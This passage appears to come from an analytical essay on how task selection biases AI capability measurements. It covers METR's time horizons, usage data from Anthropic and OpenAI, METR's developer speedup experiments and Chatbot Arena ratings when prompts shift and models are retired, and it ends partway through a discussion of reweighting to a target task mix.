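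METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research, and its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

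Longer tasks were necessary because the old suite could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. But if the longest new tasks are also the most open-ended, the kind of work will again change with length, as it does between SWAA and HCAST. A model that is good at long, well-specified programming but poor at judgement would then get a shorter horizon than it would from a suite with equally long tasks of the old kind.

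## What happens when people choose which tasks are measured?

METR chooses the tasks in its suite, but much of the other evidence about capability comes from tasks chosen by the people who use the AI system. A company that studies its customers' conversations sees only the jobs that customers thought worth trying, and a researcher who pays programmers to work with and without AI sees only the jobs they agree to submit. These two kinds of selection tend to bias results in opposite directions. Customers bring jobs they expect the system to manage, which makes it look more capable than it is, while programmers may withhold the jobs for which they most want AI, which makes it look less useful than it is.

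### Tasks that users bring to Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Anthropic's Claude models. The fourth report, released in January (Anthropic, 2026), samples conversations from November 2025, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The conversations come from Claude.ai, which mostly serves consumers, and from the API, which businesses use to connect Claude to their own software. Anthropic matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, a standard American catalogue of occupations and their tasks. It then has Claude answer questions about each conversation, including whether Claude succeeded. Anthropic plotted success against the time a person would need to do the task alone, estimated the task length at which Claude succeeds half the time, and compared it with METR's time horizon for the same model.

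| Source of tasks | Who chose the tasks | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suite | METR | about 2 hours |
| API traffic | mostly businesses | about 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai | mostly consumers | about 19 hours |

Anthropic gives selection as one reason its results differ from METR's, since users bring Claude tasks they are more confident will work. In METR's tests, a model has to attempt every task in the suite.

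METR's curve gives a rough idea of how strong the selection would have to be to explain the gaps on its own. With a β of 1, the ratio of successes to failures at length t is h/t, where h is the horizon. Suppose the sample includes every task on which Claude would succeed, but only a fraction f of those on which it would fail. The ratio in the sample is then h/(f × t), so the apparent horizon is h/f. If users leave out half of the tasks on which Claude would fail, a two-hour horizon looks like four hours. They would have to leave out 43% of those tasks to make it look like 3.5 hours, and 89% to make it look like 19 hours. With a shallower curve (a β of 0.6), the figures are 29% and 74%.

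Businesses that try out a system before building on it might well avoid a third or more of its failures. Ordinary users seem less likely to foresee three quarters or nine tenths of them, so something other than selection probably accounts for much of the 19 hours.

Anthropic's other explanation is that users can split a complex job into smaller steps and correct Claude along the way. If so, the 50% point describes a person and Claude working together, whereas METR's horizon describes the model alone. Such help is common on Claude.ai, where Anthropic classed 52% of conversations as augmentation (learning, refining a piece of work or getting feedback), while automated use dominates the API traffic. Task selection and user help could both raise the Claude.ai figure above the API figure, and we can't tell from the two figures how much each contributes. Comparing similar tasks with and without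 much back-and-forth would make this clearer, although users probably also choose to step in when a task is going badly.

The 19-hour figure is also an extrapolation. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the success rates and found where it would reach 50%. Because success on Claude.ai falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small error in the rates moves that point a long way. For example, a line that starts at 70% for very short tasks and reaches 50% at 19 hours falls about one point per hour. If the grading overstates success by five points at every length, the corrected line would reach 50% at about 14 hours.

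Claude may have graded too generously, because it judged its own work from the transcripts, which often end before anyone has tried out the result. Anthropic compared its measures with external benchmarks and found them "directionally accurate". This supports the finding that success declines with task length, but it supports any particular number of hours much less strongly.

### How users respond to a better model

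The mix of requests changed during 2025. On Claude.ai, the share of computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, fell from a peak of 40% in March to 34% in November. The share of education and library work, mainly help with coursework and teaching materials, rose from 9% in January to 15% in November. In API traffic, the computing share rose from 44% in August to 46% in November, and office and administrative work rose three points to 13%.

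The way people worked with Claude changed more. "Directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little discussion, rose from 27% of Claude.ai use in January to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic suggests that new features such as file creation and persistent memory may have encouraged people to collaborate more. A new feature can therefore change the measured success rate by changing which tasks people bring and how much they help, even if the model stays the same.

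Shifts between broad task categories do not necessarily change overall success much. Claude succeeded on 66% of Claude.ai tasks that require a college degree and 70% of those that require less than a high school education, so moving 10% of all conversations from the easier group to the harder one would lower overall success by only 0.4 percentage points. Shifts within a category are a greater risk, because one label can cover tasks of very different difficulty. Correcting software errors is the most common task in both sources, at 6% of Claude.ai conversations and 10% of API records, and it includes both fixing a missing bracket and tracking down a fault that takes a week to find.

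A better model may not have a higher success rate in usage data if people also give it harder tasks. Anthropic expects them to do this as Claude improves, though it also expects Claude's success to rise. On METR's curve, success depends only on the ratio of a task's length to the model's horizon. If a new model has twice the horizon and users bring it tasks twice as long, the overall success rate stays the same. If the tasks are three times as long, the rate falls.

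Sorting the tasks by length removes this problem as long as tasks of each length stay equally hard. Selection of constant strength also distorts a horizon less than it distorts a percentage. If users always withhold the same fraction of the tasks Claude would fail and the curve stays equally steep, selection multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. But selection changes as users learn. If they get better at predicting what Claude will get wrong, the measured horizon grows without any improvement in the model, and if success leads them to try harder tasks, the measured horizon misses part of a real improvement.

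People's choice of which tasks to give AI also influences estimates of its economic effect. Anthropic had estimated from task speedups that widespread AI adoption could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. Adjusting for the chance that Claude fails lowers the estimate to 1.2 points using success rates from Claude.ai and 1.0 using those from the API. Both sets of rates come from tasks people chose to give Claude, but the estimates apply them to corresponding work across the whole economy. If people held back the tasks Claude was most likely to fail, the adjusted estimates are still too high. Claude.ai tasks are unrepresentative in at least one respect, since they require an average of 14.4 years of education, compared with 13.2 across the economy.

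### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to delegate to coding agents. For its September 2026 report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them between January and July, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Success rates generally rose within several of the length bands. However, over the most recent six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band still involved at least one human intervention.

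OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and its trend chart also omits points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. These minimums reduce noise, but they can remove the early months for long tasks, which few people had tried yet. Excluding uncertain outcomes leaves out more of some kinds of work than others, since the merits of an experimental design may be unclear for weeks, whereas it is easy to check whether a repaired program runs. If agents do worse at work without a clear outcome, the published success rates are too high for the researchers' work as a whole.

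The kinds of work also changed. OpenAI sorted the agents' output with a scheme from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, the small units of text that a model produces. An agent that watches a training run overnight might produce far more tokens than one that fixes a bug in ten minutes, so the shares cannot be used directly in Kitagawa's formula, which needs shares of tasks.

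In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam drew a much less encouraging conclusion from the same report. He counted only the tasks that agents completed without human intervention. Agents managed 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and Naam estimated that over the full seven months they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. July's results were similar to the average for the period, which suggests little improvement.

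That comparison is weaker than it looks if the average pools all sessions, because use of the agents was growing fast and the later months would dominate the average. Suppose sessions double every month and success rises by two points a month, from 74% in January to 86% in July. July contains half of all sessions, and the pooled average is 84%. July is only two points above that average, even though success has risen by 12 points since January.

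In November, OpenAI published new figures for success without human help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. After this update, Naam estimated the 80% horizon at 16 minutes, even after raising it to account for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. He found that the horizon had grown far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts predicted.

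OpenAI's rise and Naam's near-standstill can both be correct because they concern different parts of the curve. METR's formula has two unknowns, the horizon and the steepness, so two success rates determine both. The table uses the logarithmic midpoint of each band as the length of every task in it, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer one.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
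| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied steepness, β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Implied success on a 7.5-minute task | 87% | 87% |

On these figures, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold while the 80% horizon barely changed, because success improved a lot on long tasks and hardly at all on short ones. The last two rows are rough because the calculation extends the curve far below the shorter band. They agree with Naam's readings of 86% for tasks under 15 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, but the second match is partly luck because his figure includes adjustments that this calculation does not.

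A flatter curve could mean that agents have become better at sustained work, or that researchers have become better at choosing which long tasks to give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI changed its methodology for the November comparison and cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. The company does not claim that the figures isolate a change in capability.

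### Did tasks within a length band become harder?

The length, kind and difficulty of the tasks in each band could each have changed between March and October. The success rates understate the agents' improvement if the tasks became harder, and overstate it if researchers learned to avoid tasks the agents had no chance of completing.

In the longer bands, changes in task length within a band can hide only a limited amount of growth in the horizon. Even if every task in the two-to-four-hour band had taken two hours in March and four in October, the change would cancel only one doubling. The band for tasks under 15 minutes has no lower limit, so task lengths there can drift further. If typical requests grew from two minutes to ten, that could cancel more than two doublings. This band matters most for Naam's 80% horizon.

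The kind of work could have shifted too. If the success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing serving code hold within the two-to-four-hour band, switching 10% of the band's tasks from serving code to monitoring would raise its success rate by 5.4 points. Explaining the whole 23-point rise would require switching 43% of the tasks. A shift that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could easily account for several points.

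The difficulty of tasks of the same kind and length may also have changed. OpenAI reports that researchers delegate higher-level tasks more often than before. They also use agents far more. Median daily use per researcher, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Some of that increase may come from more expensive models or longer runs, but people who delegate much more work are probably delegating jobs they used to do themselves. If they started with the jobs best suited to agents, the added ones would be harder. However, after months of daily use, people also learn how to describe a task well and when not to delegate it.

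The published rates are not enough to determine the direction or size of the bias. OpenAI could learn a lot by taking a random sample of the tasks from March, restoring the code as it was then, and running October's agents on them. Researchers' choices in October could not affect the result, but the sample would still reflect what they chose to delegate in March. A fair comparison would also require runs without human help.

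### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Naam notes that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's chart and completed none autonomously.

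Anthropic wants the index to measure the share of work that Claude leads, which depends partly on what researchers choose to delegate, so a change in those choices is not in itself an error. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) reports that the index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings by Claude, but it does not specify whether the weights stay fixed from month to month. Without that information, readers cannot tell how much of the rise comes from a changing set of tasks.

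Suppose a laboratory has work that would take people 100 hours, and Claude leads tasks that account for 10 of those hours. Claude then makes some extra analyses so easy to get that researchers request another 30 hours' worth, which nobody would have done by hand, and Claude leads all of it. If the index is weighted by current work, it rises from 10% to 31% (40 of 130 hours), but if the weights are fixed at the original 100 hours, it stays at 10%.

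Weights based on the hours people now spend would cause the opposite problem, because Claude's work would count for less the more time it saved. If Claude leads tasks that used to take 26 of the 100 hours, and people now spend only five hours supervising them, the weight of those tasks falls from 26% to 6% (5 of 79 hours). Fixed weights avoid both problems, but they gradually become outdated as the laboratory's work changes.

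### Developers who keep tasks back

METR encountered the opposite kind of selection when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. In its first experiment, from February to June 2025, experienced developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own open-source projects. METR then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long the work took. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools (METR, 2026). Its 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first experiment, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

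The results are changes in completion time, so a positive number means that tasks took longer with AI. METR sometimes writes "a speedup of −18%", which can look like a slowdown but means that tasks took 18% less time.

| Experiment and group | Change in completion time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
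| Later, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A developer who takes 19% longer completes 16% less work per hour, and one who takes 18% less time completes 22% more. Taken at face value, the estimates for the first group and the returning developers imply that the tools improved greatly within a year, but both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the new data an unreliable signal of the current effect.

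METR's main concern is that developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some would not join the study, even though METR paid participants to work on tasks they chose themselves. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, because METR might assign them to the condition without AI.

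Suppose that AI halves the time for 40% of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is 0.4 × 50%, or 20%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, then out of every 100 tasks, the experiment includes 20 that AI speeds up and 60 that it doesn't. Only a quarter of the submitted tasks benefit, so the measured saving is 0.25 × 50%, or 12.5%.

Withholding tasks can also conceal progress. If AI halved the time for only 25% of tasks a year earlier, and developers submitted every task, the first experiment would have measured a saving of 12.5%. By the second, the true saving has risen to 20%, but the measured saving is still 12.5%. As the tools improve, people become less willing to risk working without them, so the bias grows along with the effect the experiment is supposed to detect.

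The survey figures suggest a smaller bias than in this example, because they count developers who withheld *some* tasks. Suppose 40% of developers withhold half of the tasks that AI speeds up and the others submit everything. The measured saving across all submitted tasks is then 17.4%, not far below 20%. METR also notes that selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the calculation leaves out people who didn't take part because they expected the most from AI, and METR points out that these heavy users may be the people of greatest interest.

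Withholding a few tasks can also disproportionately affect an estimate of working time saved. For example, AI might make no difference on nine two-hour tasks but cut a tenth task from 20 hours to two. The average percentage saving per task would be 9%, while the saving in total hours would be 18 out of 38, or 47%. If the developer withheld the long task, both figures would drop to zero.

### Why random assignment does not remove the bias

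METR randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI, which is the usual protection against selection, so the two groups of tasks should differ only by chance. But METR could randomise only the tasks that developers submitted. The measured time saving can therefore be accurate for those tasks but wrong for the developers' work as a whole.

Dropping tasks after they have been assigned to a condition causes a different problem, because it also biases the comparison between conditions. METR found that some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks in that condition. Suppose that half of the tasks take two hours by hand and half take ten, and that AI cuts both times by 20%. The true averages are 6 hours without AI and 4.8 hours with it. If developers abandon half of the ten-hour tasks when they have to work without AI, the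 average for the tasks they finish by hand falls to 4.7 hours, and AI appears to make work 3% slower.

Several other problems make the results hard to interpret. Some developers chose different kinds of tasks to suit what agents do well, so the time saved on a given task no longer measures the value gained. Others produced work of different quality with AI, for example with more or fewer tests. Developers who used several agents also had trouble reporting the time for one task, because they worked on another while they waited.

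The two experiments are also hard to compare because they differed in pay, people and projects. METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept tasks without AI. The ten returning developers are a selected part of the original group, since they were willing to take part again. The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. The 14-point gap between the returning and new developers' estimates could therefore reflect differences in the projects or the people, or it could be chance, since the intervals are wide.

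METR still thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit to these developers. Based on conversations with participants, it also believes AI probably sped them up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it considers the experiment only very weak evidence of how much more. Developers have themselves reported very large gains, but METR's earlier study found such reports quite unreliable.

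### Differences between tasks and developers

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a re-analysis posted on an online forum, looked for signs of selection in the tasks that developers did submit. The choice of tasks has a larger effect on the measured speedup if AI helps much more with some tasks than with others. The overall speedup in that experiment was about 6%. The estimated speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others.

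A gap in this direction is what we would expect if developers can partly foresee where AI will help, but it is too small for the mix of these two kinds of task to explain a very large hidden benefit. If half of all real work had a large predicted saving, the average speedup would be 8.5%, and if all of it did, the speedup would be 12%. For the hidden benefit to be much larger, the withheld tasks would have to be unlike even the promising tasks that developers submitted. The task that took 20 hours by hand and two with AI certainly was.

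The re-analysis also allowed the effect of AI to vary between developers, and its estimates ranged from 5% to 25% depending on the context. It then combined an adjustment for tasks with one for developers to get an overall speedup of 20%. Its author chose values that lean towards high speedups to explore how much selection might matter, and does not offer 20% as a best guess. The figure depends on assumptions about people and tasks that METR did not observe, and the experiment cannot confirm those assumptions.

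### Redesigning the experiment

The most direct of several solutions METR has proposed is a shorter, more intensive experiment, possibly with higher pay, so that developers are more willing to work without AI and to finish the tasks they start. But even high pay may not persuade the heaviest AI users if they now find working without it intolerable.

METR could also give developers a fixed set of tasks instead of letting them submit their own, which would stop them from withholding the tasks that AI does best. But METR would then have to choose tasks that represent real work, and it would lose the main attraction of the original design, which was that developers worked on tasks they chose in projects they knew.

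Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. This gives them less reason to withhold particular tasks. But a developer who dislikes doing half of the work without AI will dislike doing all of it that way even more, so METR expects more selection in who agrees to take part. The experiment would also have less statistical power, because it would compare a few dozen people instead of hundreds of tasks.

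Researchers can study records of ordinary work without forbidding developers to use AI. METR mentions aggregate statistics, such as the roughly 4% of code changes on the hosting site GitHub that list Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code as their author, and detailed transcripts of developers' sessions. But these developers decide when to use AI, presumably choosing tasks where they expect it to help. Comparing their AI-assisted tasks with the rest would probably overestimate the benefit, because the tasks are subject to the same kind of selection as in Claude's usage data. METR also hopes to learn from careful questionnaires combined with studies of how developers spend their time.

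The remaining approach is to test the agents without any developers. METR continues to build such evaluations. In July 2026 it described one called the expenditure horizon, which uses optimisation problems that people have already worked on extensively (METR, 2026). It gives each attempt a continuous score instead of a pass or a failure, so evaluators need fewer attempts to detect a difference between models. Neither users nor participants can change the sample by withholding tasks. But problems with a measurable score are only part of a developer's job, and an agent's result on them does not measure how much time a person would save by working with the agent.

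## Can head-to-head votes rank systems while the prompts change?

Users choose the tasks on Chatbot Arena too, but two AI systems answer every prompt, and the user votes only on which answer is better. If people start asking harder questions, both systems get them, so the result won't necessarily change. This makes votes less sensitive to difficulty than the success rates in Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage data. Votes are still sensitive to the kind of prompt, since one system may be better at conversation and another at code. Rankings can therefore become unreliable when some systems are removed from the site before the prompts change.

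### From votes to ratings

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how people vote on a site now run by the company Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, and two models picked by the site answer side by side with their names hidden. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting. The site calls each comparison a battle. University researchers launched the site in 2023, and Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

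A ranking by win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for rating competitors on the basis of paired comparisons. It gives each system i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A system with twice the strength of another should therefore win two votes out of three. Leaderboards usually convert a strength π into a rating R = 400 × log₁₀ π plus a constant. On this scale, a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 50 points to every rating changes none of the predictions.

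The fitting procedure finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. At those ratings, each system's predicted number of wins against the opponents it met equals its actual number. Two systems that never met can still be compared if a chain of shared opponents connects them.

The formula doesn't depend on the prompt, so each system's single number has to hold for every prompt. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, illustrate the risk with three players. Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis. Tom is probably better than Ronald at chess, but these results don't indicate which of the two would win at tennis.

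### A system that leaves too early

Suppose that systems X, Y and Z have different strengths in conversation and coding, and that the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly for each kind of prompt. Fixing Y's rating at 1100 throughout makes the columns comparable.

| System | Rating on chat prompts | Rating on coding prompts |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1200 | 1000 |
| Y | 1100 | 1100 |
| Z | 1000 | 1300 |

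On chat prompts, X beats Y 64% of the time and Z 76%. On coding prompts, Z beats Y 76% of the time and X 85%. All the prompts are chat in the first period and coding in the second. Voters compare each pair 1,000 times per period, and the site fits one set of ratings to all the votes. The next table shows the ratings when all three systems stay and when the site withdraws Z after the first period.

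| System | All three stay | Z leaves after the first period |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1104 | 1117 |
| Y | 1100 | 1100 |
| Z | 1138 | 961 |

Z drops from first place to last, although it is the same system in both columns and by far the best at what users now ask. Its record is 600 wins in 2,000 chat battles. Votes from the second period can affect its rating only indirectly, by changing the ratings of X and Y, and they contain no information about how well Z codes. The margin of error on Z's rating would be less than 20 points either way, far too small to explain the 177 points it lost by leaving.

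Withdrawing early can also make a system look better than it is. If X had left instead of Z, X would have stayed in first place, 139 points ahead of Z, despite being the worst of the three at coding.

Z's departure also affects the systems that remain. X's lead over Y grows from 4 points to 17, because X's chat wins over Z still count but the coding battles X would have lost never take place.

### How much have the prompts changed?

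The mix of prompts on Chatbot Arena has changed. Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site, found that the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese rose from between 5% and 7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, then fell to 6.2% by January 2025. Mathematics, coding and multi-turn conversations also became more common.

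The language figures after August 2024 come from a much smaller sample of battles, all involving Cohere's own models. This probably does not distort the figures much, because the site assigns the models and visitors do not know which ones they are using.

Many models also stopped appearing in battles. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost no battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, although the site's published code listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues report that 80% of proprietary models were withdrawn, compared with 88% to 89% of models whose weights or full source are public. Open models were therefore somewhat more likely to be left with a rating based on old prompts.

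### The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh and colleagues simulated battles between four models, A to D, to see what happens when prompts change and a model leaves. The models competed on two kinds of task, and their win rates differed sharply between the tasks. For example, B beat D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. The first 1,000 battles were mostly on the first task, and the next 1,000 were mostly on the second. In one scenario all four models took part throughout, and in the other D left after the first 1,000 battles. Singh and colleagues calculated the ratings with Chatbot Arena's published code.

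Without D's later battles, A and D ranked lower than they did with the full record, and B and C ranked higher. If the two tasks are equally common overall, the assigned win rates imply the order A, B, D, C when all four models stay and B, A, C, D when D leaves, so D's departure also changes the ranks of the three models that stay.

The simulated preferences also conflict with the Bradley-Terry formula within a single task, which could have caused some of the distortion. On the second task, A beats D 80% of the time and D beats B 80% of the time. Each result means odds of 4 to 1, so the formula predicts odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, for A against B. In the simulation, A wins only 50% of those battles, loses 30% and ties the rest. But the ranking can fail without this conflict. X, Y and Z follow the formula perfectly on each kind of prompt, and Z is still ranked in the wrong place.

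The simulation uses invented win rates, so it shows that withdrawal can reorder a ranking but not how much it has changed the real one. The effect of language alone is probably modest. For closely matched systems, a rating over mixed prompts is roughly the average of the ratings on each kind of prompt, weighted by each kind's share. Suppose a model is 50 points stronger, relative to its rivals, on Russian prompts than on others. The increase in Russian from 1% to 15.7% of prompts would then raise its rating by about 7 points if it stayed on the site. Singh and colleagues' formula for sampling error gives a margin of about 12 points either way for a rating based on 3,000 votes. A specialist coding model could miss out on a larger gain, and several shifts in the same direction would add up.

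There is also some direct evidence from model versions that did not change. Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of such models. If the newer prompts had generally favoured weaker models, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes would have fallen. That share showed no trend in 2024 (0.00 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). An average change of more than about 2 percentage points, or about 13 rating points, over those seven and a half months is therefore unlikely.

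This is reassuring about the average pair, but a ranking can change even if the average does not. Some of the stronger models may have gained from the new prompts while others lost. The data also cannot show how a withdrawn model would have done after it left, which matters most here.

Chen and colleagues found that voters became much less satisfied over time. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 points a month, and the rise remained after controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. They conclude that people became harder to please. A satisfaction score would have made unchanged models appear to get worse, but voters' choices between two answers stayed stable. Head-to-head votes therefore have an advantage over absolute ratings when standards change, though changes in the kind of prompt can still skew them.

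### Would it help to keep every system in play?

Singh and colleagues think the ratings would probably remain reliable if the site kept sampling every model as the prompts changed. Each pair would then be compared on the same mix of prompts, and no model's rating would rise or fall because of when it was sampled. The X, Y and Z example supports this, since Z comes first when all three systems stay.

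Even then, the ratings describe the average prompt over the site's history. Z leads Y by 38 points when everyone stays, but by 200 on the coding prompts that people now write. A buyer who used the ratings to choose a coding model would get the right order at the top but badly underestimate the gap.

New models also cannot meet the condition, because they missed the earlier prompts. Suppose all three systems stay and an exact copy of Z joins at the start of the second period, playing 1,000 battles against each of the three. The copy's rating ends up about 110 points higher than Z's, even though the two split their own battles evenly. This happens because Z's rating includes its losses at chat, while the copy never faced chat prompts. On a real leaderboard, the gap would look like progress from one release to the next.

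A site could avoid both problems by rating only currently active models, using only votes from a period when all of them were present. In the example, ratings based on the second period alone would recover the coding column exactly. But the site would have fewer votes for each rating, and it could no longer compare current models with those that had left.

### What the operators changed

LMArena, as the site was then called, replied to the paper in 2025 with *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The reply lists several factual objections, mostly about private testing and the share of data that different developers receive. None concerns the simulation in which a model leaves. LMArena promised to be clearer about how it retires models and to mark the retired ones.

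Most of the public dispute was about private testing, which can distort ratings even if the prompts never change. A developer that tests many versions anonymously and publishes only the highest-scoring one will tend to publish a version whose score was inflated by chance. Vote rigging, in which people work out which model wrote an answer and vote for it regardless of quality, is also a separate problem from changing prompts.

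LMArena now withdraws models more openly, which is the main change in how it handles withdrawals. Under its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site has listed retired models publicly since 15 June 2025, which answers the objection that models disappeared without notice. The policy also allowed the site to remove a model from the leaderboard a month after it stopped being publicly available, which at least keeps readers from relying on an outdated rating.

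A model can still affect the other models' scores after it is removed from a leaderboard. Arena counts battles against unlisted models because they help reduce the variance of the remaining scores, according to an August 2025 entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This is reasonable if the prompts are stable, but if they have changed, the old battles add bias even as they reduce random error. In the example, X and Y are 4 points apart when every model is present. Keeping Z's votes after its removal gives a 17-point gap, while discarding them all puts X and Y level, which is closer to the original result.

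The rules for choosing which models meet have also changed. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented a sampling algorithm that favours pairs whose results are still uncertain, but Singh and colleagues found no evidence that the site was using it. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* later gave more battles to models with high or uncertain ratings. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* described sampling as typically uniform, with extra battles for new and leading models. More even sampling partly answers the complaint that a few large developers received most of the battles, but it applies only to models that still appear in battles.

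Arena can still retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears, or when several developers offer cheaper and better ones. Singh and colleagues had proposed retiring the lowest-rated 30% of models within each of three groups (proprietary, open-weight and open-source). That would spread withdrawals more evenly among the groups, but the retired models' ratings would be just as outdated.

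Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, claims that scores remain unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities, because the calculation reweights the votes. Reweighting can compensate for a model having few battles of some kind, but a model with none, like Z in coding, has no votes to reweight.

Separate leaderboards for different kinds of prompt deal with drift more directly. In November 2025 Arena introduced an Expert category for the most demanding 5.5% of prompts, and eight occupational categories, including software, mathematics and medicine. A shift from chat to coding cannot distort a rating based only on coding prompts. But a retired model still has no votes on the newer prompts, and the prompts within a category can change too. When Arena tightened its definition of the coding category in October 2025, it also applied the new definition to old votes,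 so at least the definition was the same for every period.

Since September 2025, Arena has labelled the score of a model tested before release as "preliminary" until enough votes arrive after the release, and it warns that the score may shift as prompts and votes change. It gives no similar warning for retired models, whose scores cannot be updated with new votes. Arena also publishes a range of possible ranks for each model, but it bases the range on the usual confidence intervals, which do not allow for drift.

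In 2026 the operators themselves changed the mix of prompts. Since March, Arena has turned 10% of its direct-chat sessions, in which a user talks to one model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. It began counting votes from these battles on 12 May and planned to add the earlier ones, collected since March. According to Arena, these battles involve longer and harder prompts, with more coding and more instructions to follow. Arena corrected for two new biases in the votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation. Neither correction adjusts for the change in prompts, and models that left Arena before March have no votes from these battles. On 26 October Arena also began counting image battles from its agent mode towards its image leaderboard.

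Arena could still collect some of the missing battles by bringing back a few retired models with public weights, which can be run again at any time, and giving them a small share of current prompts. The difference between their old and new ratings would measure how much the change in prompts matters in practice, which cannot be determined from the simulation or the existing votes.

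## When does reweighting to a fixed task mix remove the bias?

If evaluators know which mix of tasks a score should represent, they can correct a sample with a different mix by giving more weight to underrepresented tasks. Pollsters do the same when too few young people answer a survey. The correction needs no new test runs, but it works only under two conditions and can make a score much less precise.

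### From sampled shares to target shares

*Post-stratification* keeps the success rate observed in each stratum and replaces the sampled shares with the target's. If qₖ is the target share of stratum k and pₖ the observed success rate there, the reweighted score is

T = Σ qₖ pₖ

In the earlier example, the system that succeeds on 80% of short tasks and 30% of long ones scored only 50% on a sample with 40% short tasks. If the target mix has 70% short tasks, the system's reweighted score is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30, or 65%, the same as at the first measurement. The improved system, which succeeds on 88% of short tasks and 38% of long ones, gets a reweighted score of 73%, which recovers its 8-point gain.

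Weighting the individual tasks gives the same result. Each task's weight is its stratum's target share divided by its sampled share, here 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 for a short task and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for a long one. This version, called *importance weighting*, also works for features that vary continuously, such as length, without cutting them into bands. Suppose task x has probability q(x) in the target and π(x) in the sample, and the system succeeds on it with probability y(x). With a weight of q(x)/π(x), the expected weighted result is

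Σ π(x) × [q(x)/π(x)] × y(x) = Σ q(x) y(x)

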